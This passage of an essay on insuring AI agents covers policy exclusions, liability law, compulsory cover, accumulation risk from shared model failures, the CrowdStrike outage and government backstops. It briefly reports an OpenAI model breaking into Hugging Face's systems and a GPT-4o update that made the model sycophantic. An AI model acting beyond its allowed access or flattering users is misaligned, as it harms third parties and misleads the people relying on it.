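Insurers' requirements vary as much as their triggers. AIUC requires its own certificate, and Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring its performance. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance. Hopkins suggests asking who checks the system's output, how the company trains its staff and what liability terms its contracts contain. These are sensible questions for a firm of solicitors that uses AI to draft documents, but they don't cover what the system can do without approval, which would be much more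 useful to know about an agent with access to a payment system.

Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Those limits are ample for the retailer, but the largest companies need 10 to 100 times as much, according to Trout and colleagues. Binance's $6.3 billion theft was 126 times the higher limit. Kenneally likewise thinks specialist products mostly cover frequent, bounded losses.

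Exclusions could eventually complement this kind of cover. Insuraviews expects insurers to split their AI exclusions into blanket exclusions and those that restore cover for AI use that is disclosed and auditable. Under the second type, the retailer would lose its cover for the agent unless it could produce logs and a list of permissions. Losing that cover would be a much stronger incentive than cyber insurers' discounts, which are 25% at most, but only if the retailer knew about the clause. Kenneally says many companies have lost AI cover without realising it.

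### Harms that give an insurer no reason to act

An exclusion doesn't remove every incentive to prevent a loss, because the loss may fall on the company that could have prevented it. If a check on outgoing messages removes a 2% yearly chance of the leak, it saves the retailer and any insurer a combined $10,000 a year on average (2% of the $500,000 loss). With a cyber policy that covers $370,000, the insurer saves $7,400 of this and the retailer saves $2,600. Without the policy, a retailer that can pay for the whole loss saves the full $10,000, so it should still buy the check for $8,000.

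Preventing the customers' $200,000 loss is worth another $4,000 a year, but neither the retailer nor its insurer receives any of that benefit. If the check cost $12,000, its total benefit would exceed its cost, but nobody in a position to buy it would gain by doing so.

Some victims can't sue because they can't prove who harmed them, as with these frauds. Others don't know an agent was involved, or have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. CSIS describes a related difficulty after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and little explicit leverage. It asked for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed.

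Insurers don't pay the part of a loss above a policy's limit. With a $50 million limit and no deductible, the insurer pays $50 million whether a disaster costs $60 million or $200 million, so a control that reduces the loss from $200 million to $60 million saves it nothing. The insurer still benefits if the disaster never happens, so it should favour controls that make a very large loss less likely over controls such as least privilege, which mostly limit the size of the loss.

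Contracts can also move losses away from the company best placed to prevent them. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms, CSIS reports. If the retailer pays $30,000 a year, it can recover at most 6% of its $500,000 loss. If a thousand such retailers had twenty such leaks a year between them, the provider would owe at most $600,000 of the $10 million in losses. If the provider spent $2 million on improving the model and halved the leaks, the retailers would save $5 million a year, but the provider's liability would fall by only $300,000. Fear of losing customers might persuade the provider to make the improvement anyway, but its liability insurer would have little reason to press for it.

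These caps have exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect business customers against certain intellectual property claims. A cap binds only the parties to the contract, so an injured outsider may still be able to sue the provider.

Many companies will have no insurer. Most small and medium-sized ones don't buy cyber insurance, and they have no obvious reason to be keener on AI cover. Criminals are even harder for insurers to reach. A thief who uses an AI model to write forged emails isn't going to buy liability insurance for it. The victim's insurer can ask the victim for better defences, but it has no influence over the thief.

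Cyber insurance gives a rough idea of the total size of these gaps. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. The range is wide partly because people disagree about what to include in the total, as the German figures showed. If insurers halved only the losses they pay for, total losses would fall by between 0.5% and 5%. The actual reduction would be larger, because a control that prevents an insured loss usually prevents the uninsured part of the same incident too. For example, the message check would save the customers' $200,000 even though the insurer required it only to protect its own $370,000.

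### How liability law moves the boundary

A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so a change in the law can give it a reason to care about a harm it previously ignored. Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the company took too little care. Britain mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited by CSIS, so victims there have to prove negligence even though courts haven't settled what proper care with AI means. If only half of deserving victims can prove it, a control that prevents harm saves the insurer only half of what that harm would have cost the victims.

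The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software and AI systems count as products, so someone injured by a defective system can claim from its maker without proving negligence. But it wouldn't help the retailer's customers much, because neither a breach of privacy nor a purely financial loss creates liability under the directive without another kind of damage, such as a recognised psychological injury. The customers would have to rely on data protection law.

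The directive may have modest effects even for injuries. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, argues that it keeps the limitations that made the 1985 version "largely ineffective". The European Commission has also withdrawn a separate directive on AI liability. Makers of agents that can cause physical harm now have more reason to buy product liability cover, and their insurers have more reason to test the agents, but how much more won't be clear until courts have decided some cases.

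In the United States, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would help victims who, like Hugging Face, have no contract with the developer. It would also give a developer's insurer a reason to ask how the developer contains its models during tests. Whether the Act would cover the retailer's leak depends on how the final text defines an unintended action and divides responsibility between developer and deployer.

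Some reforms would have the opposite effect. The licensing proposals offer a legal presumption for passing an audit, which would make it harder for victims to recover money. The insurer would then have less to lose if a certified agent turned out to be dangerous.

### What compulsory insurance would change

Compulsory insurance addresses companies that go uninsured or cannot pay for the harm they cause. Massachusetts required car owners to have liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. A similar rule for agents would keep careful retailers in the insurance market, which would reduce adverse selection. It would also mean that a retailer refused by one insurer could not use its agent until it found a less demanding one.

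The amount of compulsory cover strongly affects how large a discount the insurer would offer for the message check, which costs $8,000. Suppose the law changed so that customers could recover all $450,000 of their losses from the leak (the $250,000 settlement and the $200,000 they now bear). With compulsory cover of only $100,000, the check would save the insurer $2,000 a year, so it wouldn't offer a discount large enough to pay for the check. With cover of $500,000, the check would save it $9,000 a year. The law would also have to restrict exclusions. Otherwise the retailer could comply by buying a general liability policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion attached.

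The current proposals apply to developers rather than retailers. Besides the Institute for Law & AI's proposal, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. CSIS objects that America has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This is a strong objection to copying the nuclear rules for every deployer, but a weaker one to a rule for frontier developers, since there are so few of them.

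A larger difficulty is finding someone to sell the cover. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks by October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they insure. If the law accepted captives, a developer could meet the requirement without any outside underwriter examining its models. If the law rejected them and required billions of dollars of cover, developers might have to stop work or ask governments to provide the rest.

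## What happens when one model fails for many policyholders

If a thousand retailers' agents all run on one provider's model, a fault in that model could cause a thousand claims in a week, instead of the usual twenty a year. Insurers call this accumulation risk. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

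### Why selling more policies stops helping

Suppose half of each retailer's risk comes from its own set-up and half from the model. In an ordinary year, each retailer has a 1% chance of losing $500,000, which is an expected loss of $5,000. There is also a 1% chance each year that the model fails and every retailer loses $500,000. The average expected loss per policy is

0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $9,950

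This is almost the same as the $10,000 in the earlier examples, but the risk to the insurer is very different. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Here *q* is the yearly chance of a shared failure, *S* is the expected claim per policy if one happens, and *I* is the expected claim in an ordinary year. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is the square root of the variance, or √(0.01 × 0.99) × $495,000 ≈ $49,250.

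| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average claim, all losses independent | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $69,800 | $69,800 |
| 100 | $6,980 | $49,500 |
| 1,000 | $2,210 | $49,280 |
| 10,000 | $700 | $49,250 |

If losses were independent, an insurer of 1,000 retailers would pay more than 32 claims, or $16 million, in fewer than one year in 200. About $10 million of its $15.4 million in premiums is available for claims, so it needs roughly $6 million of its own capital to survive nearly every year. With the shared failure, it needs about $490 million. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money (an invented but modest figure), the capital costs $24,500 per policy instead of $300. The retailer would then pay more than $34,000, before the insurer's other expenses, to insure an expected loss of $9,950.

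The premium formula from Xu and colleagues gives a similar result if the insurer applies it to the whole portfolio. For a very large portfolio, the average claim in the worst 5% of years is $104,000 per policy. With the settings from their database example, the premium is about $41,600, compared with $13,400 if all losses were independent. But Xu and colleagues apply the charge for extreme losses to each episode separately. That charge would be the same whether losses were linked or independent, because a single retailer's overall chance of losing $500,000 is the same in both cases.

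Past results give little warning of a shared failure. In an ordinary year, an insurer charging $15,400 would pay out about a third of its premiums and look well run. It has an 82% chance of going twenty years without such a failure.

An insurer can reduce the problem by spreading its customers among model providers. If it divided them equally among three providers whose models failed independently, the standard deviation would fall to about $28,400 and a single failure would cost $167 million. It can't spread them much further, since three providers hold over 80% of the business market. Their failures also may not be independent. Trout and colleagues point to attacks that work on every major model and to flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

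Insurers also have to watch for shared causes of loss other than the model. Three companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. One appeal court ruling could make thousands of deployers liable for something they had assumed was legal.

### What a deployer's controls can still do

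The retailer can truthfully report an approval step and narrow permissions, but the insurer can't use either to predict whether the provider's next update will be faulty. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then withdrew it within a week because many users found the model sycophantic. A similar change in the model behind a refund agent might make the agent agree too readily with customers who demand money.

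The retailer's controls can still limit the damage if they work independently of the model. The $12,000 daily limit in the payment system caps each retailer's loss from a faulty model at $36,000 over a three-day weekend. If all thousand retailers have the limit, the most the insurer can lose to bad refunds in such a weekend falls from $500 million to $36 million. An insurer that values least privilege only by how much it reduces one retailer's expected loss will therefore undervalue it.

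A control that depends on the same model as the agent may fail when the agent does. If a second copy of the model checks the agent's refunds, the faulty update could cause the agent to issue excessive refunds and the checker to approve them. Underwriters should therefore ask which provider's model runs each automated check.

Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup connection to a rival provider, and that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. Backups are useful in an outage, because the software can detect that the model has stopped responding. They help much less when the model keeps responding but gives wrong answers, since nothing triggers the switch to the backup.

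### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers around the world, hitting many cyber insurance policyholders at once. Parametrix estimates in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500 and that insurance would cover no more than 10 to 20% of their direct losses. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter put the total insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion, according to Insurance Insider US's *CrowdStrike industry loss estimated at $300mn-$1bn*. CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, or roughly 3 to 10% of the world's yearly cyber premiums.

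Insurers paid so little partly because large companies had high deductibles and low limits compared with what an outage could cost them. Waiting periods also reduced payouts. A cyber policy normally pays for lost business only if the disruption lasts longer than a set time, typically four to 12 hours, according to CFO Brew's *Insured losses from CrowdStrike outage likely minimal* (2024). CrowdStrike issued a fix quickly, and many companies were running again before the waiting period ended.

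Suppose a shop loses $10,000 an hour and its policy has an eight-hour waiting period. It gets nothing for a seven-hour outage. For a ten-hour outage, many policies would pay $20,000, which covers only the last two hours. Coalition pays from the start of the outage once the waiting period has passed, so it would pay up to $100,000. Insurers' losses from an outage that hits many policyholders can therefore rise sharply if the repair takes a few hours longer.

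Losses from the outage varied widely among companies. Parametrix puts the average at $143 million for airlines and $6 million for manufacturers. Most of the affected companies could not have prevented CrowdStrike's mistake, but they differed in how much they depended on the computers that failed. An insurer of agents could ask how long a retailer can manage without its agent and whether staff can process refunds by hand. The answers would help predict the size of a shared loss, but not its probability.

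Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. Jonatan Hatzor, Parametrix's chief executive, pointed out that an insurer with many small customers therefore did much better than one that specialised in the largest companies. Having many small customers may not protect insurers of AI agents in the same way, because a small shop and an airline may well use the same model.

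CyberCube said the CrowdStrike outage could be the largest single insured loss in the 20-year history of cyber insurance, yet it also said to expect an event like it every two to six years. The market was much smaller for most of those 20 years, which partly explains how such a frequent event could set a record. The market's small size also means that insurers' estimates of much worse events depend on models that nobody has been able to test. People in the industry later called the financial effects negligible but the outage a "close call", according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*.

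The outage is a fairly good guide to what would happen if a model provider went offline for a morning, but not if a model made agents overpay or leak data. People notice a crashed computer at once, whereas an agent that refunds too much could carry on for weeks. Waiting periods normally apply to lost business, so only deductibles, limits and exclusions would reduce claims for money wrongly paid or for a lawsuit over a leak.

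### Scenarios for a failed model

Insurers prepare for hurricanes by estimating what a particular storm would cost them. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modelled a cyberattack on a major payment system and put the cost to the world economy at $3.5 trillion. No comparable public scenario seems to exist for the failure of an AI model. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still asking risk modellers to start work on one, and said that nobody was systematically tracking what share of agents relied on the same few providers.

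The Lloyd's Market Association published its first report on AI loss scenarios in January 2026. According to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*, the association surveyed 144 people at Lloyd's insurers, nearly all underwriters, about which AI losses seemed plausible and how large they might be. An insurer can use their opinions to decide which scenarios to study, but not to work out what a bad update would cost across its portfolio.

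CyberCube's report on AI catastrophes treats AI both as a new method of attack and as a single point of failure. In April 2026, in *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting*, the company called on modellers to begin including AI because cloud companies and model providers could become shared points of failure. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* gives a 10% chance that a cyber insurer's loss ratio will exceed plan by 20 percentage points. That estimate covers cyber losses from all causes, and CyberCube discusses it because Anthropic's Mythos model is so good at finding software flaws. A new model can thus raise claims for many policyholders even if it works perfectly and none of them uses it.

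An insurer could make its own rough estimate from each customer's provider and the largest loss that customer's agent can cause, which it should already want to know. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 retailers use one provider, and half of those have the daily refund limit. If that provider's model fails over a long weekend, the insurer could owe $36,000 for each of the 200 retailers with the limit and $500,000 for each of the 200 without it, or about $107 million. The total would be unreliable if the limits were self-attested, because dozens of customers could misunderstand what counts as a limit in the same way.

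### Excluding the provider's failures

The main remedy is to exclude shared failures from the policy. Trout and colleagues call this the most workable approach today, and think accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable with such exclusions. In the example, excluding the shared failure lowers the insurer's expected claim from $9,950 to $4,950 and removes nearly all the need for extra capital. The retailer bears the other $5,000 of expected loss, which comes from the shared failure it can do little to prevent.

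Trout and colleagues suggest a very broad exclusion for losses from failures of the underlying model "such as hallucinations, outages, or systemic defects". Hallucinations are among the main things companies want to insure against, and the ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from them. Excluding only large outages would give customers much more useful cover, but the insurer would still be exposed to losses if a model made every agent built on it overpay.

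An insurer could instead cap what it pays for any one model failure across all its customers. With a $50 million cap, each of the thousand retailers would get $50,000 of its $500,000 loss. But a retailer couldn't know in advance how much its policy would pay, because that would depend on how many others claimed.

Applying any of these clauses requires establishing what caused the loss. Suppose the retailer has told its agent to be generous to loyal customers. The provider updates the model, which starts treating anyone who has bought two kettles as loyal. The insurer blames the update, and the retailer blames its own instructions, since its policy covers only its own mistakes. To settle this, an investigator would need a log of the model version, the instructions and the agent's actions, and would ideally rerun the same requests on the old model. The provider may have retired the old model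 by then, or may refuse access in order to protect trade secrets. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a deployer's, and that an exclusion would then only move the uncertainty from the policy's terms to the handling of claims.

An insurer with many customers has evidence that a single retailer lacks. If 300 retailers with different instructions all start overpaying on the day of a model update, the update is almost certainly a cause. A retailer whose losses began a month earlier probably has its own problem.

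The policy also has to define what counts as one loss. Suppose one fault causes the agent to make twenty wrong refunds of $300, and the deductible is $2,000 per loss. The insurer pays $4,000 if the refunds count as a single loss and nothing if they count as twenty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest stating in the policy whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

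Exclusions also weaken the pressure on model providers, because the insurer no longer has a reason to ask how they test their updates. The retailer still cares, but it has little bargaining power, and its contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. Ordinary software follows the same pattern. The credits CrowdStrike offered customers after its outage, about $60 million according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, were about 1% of what the Fortune 500 lost.

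### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about absorb AI catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, they suggest several arrangements that could work together.

One option is a mutual, in which the leading AI developers would insure each other as American nuclear operators do. If five equal members shared a $20 billion loss, each would owe $4 billion, so each would have good reason to inspect the others and help pay for joint safety research. But five members are too few to spread risk well, especially if they build their models in similar ways. They also compete fiercely and may not want the others to examine an unreleased model. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to be independent of any single member, which could be difficult in a market that three companies dominate.

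A mutual also pays only what its members owe. Under providers' current contracts, the mutual would pay the thousand retailers very little and would have little reason to prevent their losses. Trout and colleagues also propose no-fault liability for certain catastrophic harms. That might give the mutual more reason to prevent losses, but it would help the retailers only if the law counted their losses among those harms and overrode the contracts.

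Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up money that the insurer keeps if a defined catastrophe happens. Otherwise, the investors get it back with high interest. In a hypothetical $100 million bond, if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% and investors want 6% above the safe rate, the insurer pays $6 million a year to cover an expected loss of $1 million. Such bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

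Some scholars hope the price of these bonds would show how dangerous investors think frontier AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt it, because investors know far less than developers and someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. For the same reason, the bonds would encourage care only if investors could identify careful developers and charge them less.

The third arrangement is a government backstop, which has two American precedents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. After the September 11 attacks, insurers began excluding terrorism, and the lack of cover halted construction projects and grounded airlines. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 then gave insurers a government backstop.

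Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues prefer the nuclear model. They regard the terrorism programme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made those it protects less careful. The nuclear model does better because the industry pays a great deal before the government pays anything. But the industry has no financial incentive to reduce only the losses above its layer. In a $20 billion accident, insurers and the industry would pay $13.5 billion and the government $6.5 billion. A safeguard that reduced the damage to $14 billion would save the government $6 billion and the industry nothing, though the industry would gain from preventing the accident altogether.

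CSIS sees two difficulties in applying the nuclear model to AI. AI models are far more widespread than reactors, so it is much less clear who should pay for the industry's layer. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely to avoid disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake. CSIS therefore recommends that Congress prepare a backstop now but wait for loss data before putting it into effect.

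The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a specialised market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. Even an unused backstop may do harm, though, because a developer that expects the government to pay for the worst disasters may take more risks. But Trout and colleagues point out that governments can't credibly promise to let critical industries collapse, so developers can already expect some help. A formal backstop would at least let the government charge them for it and set security requirements in advance.
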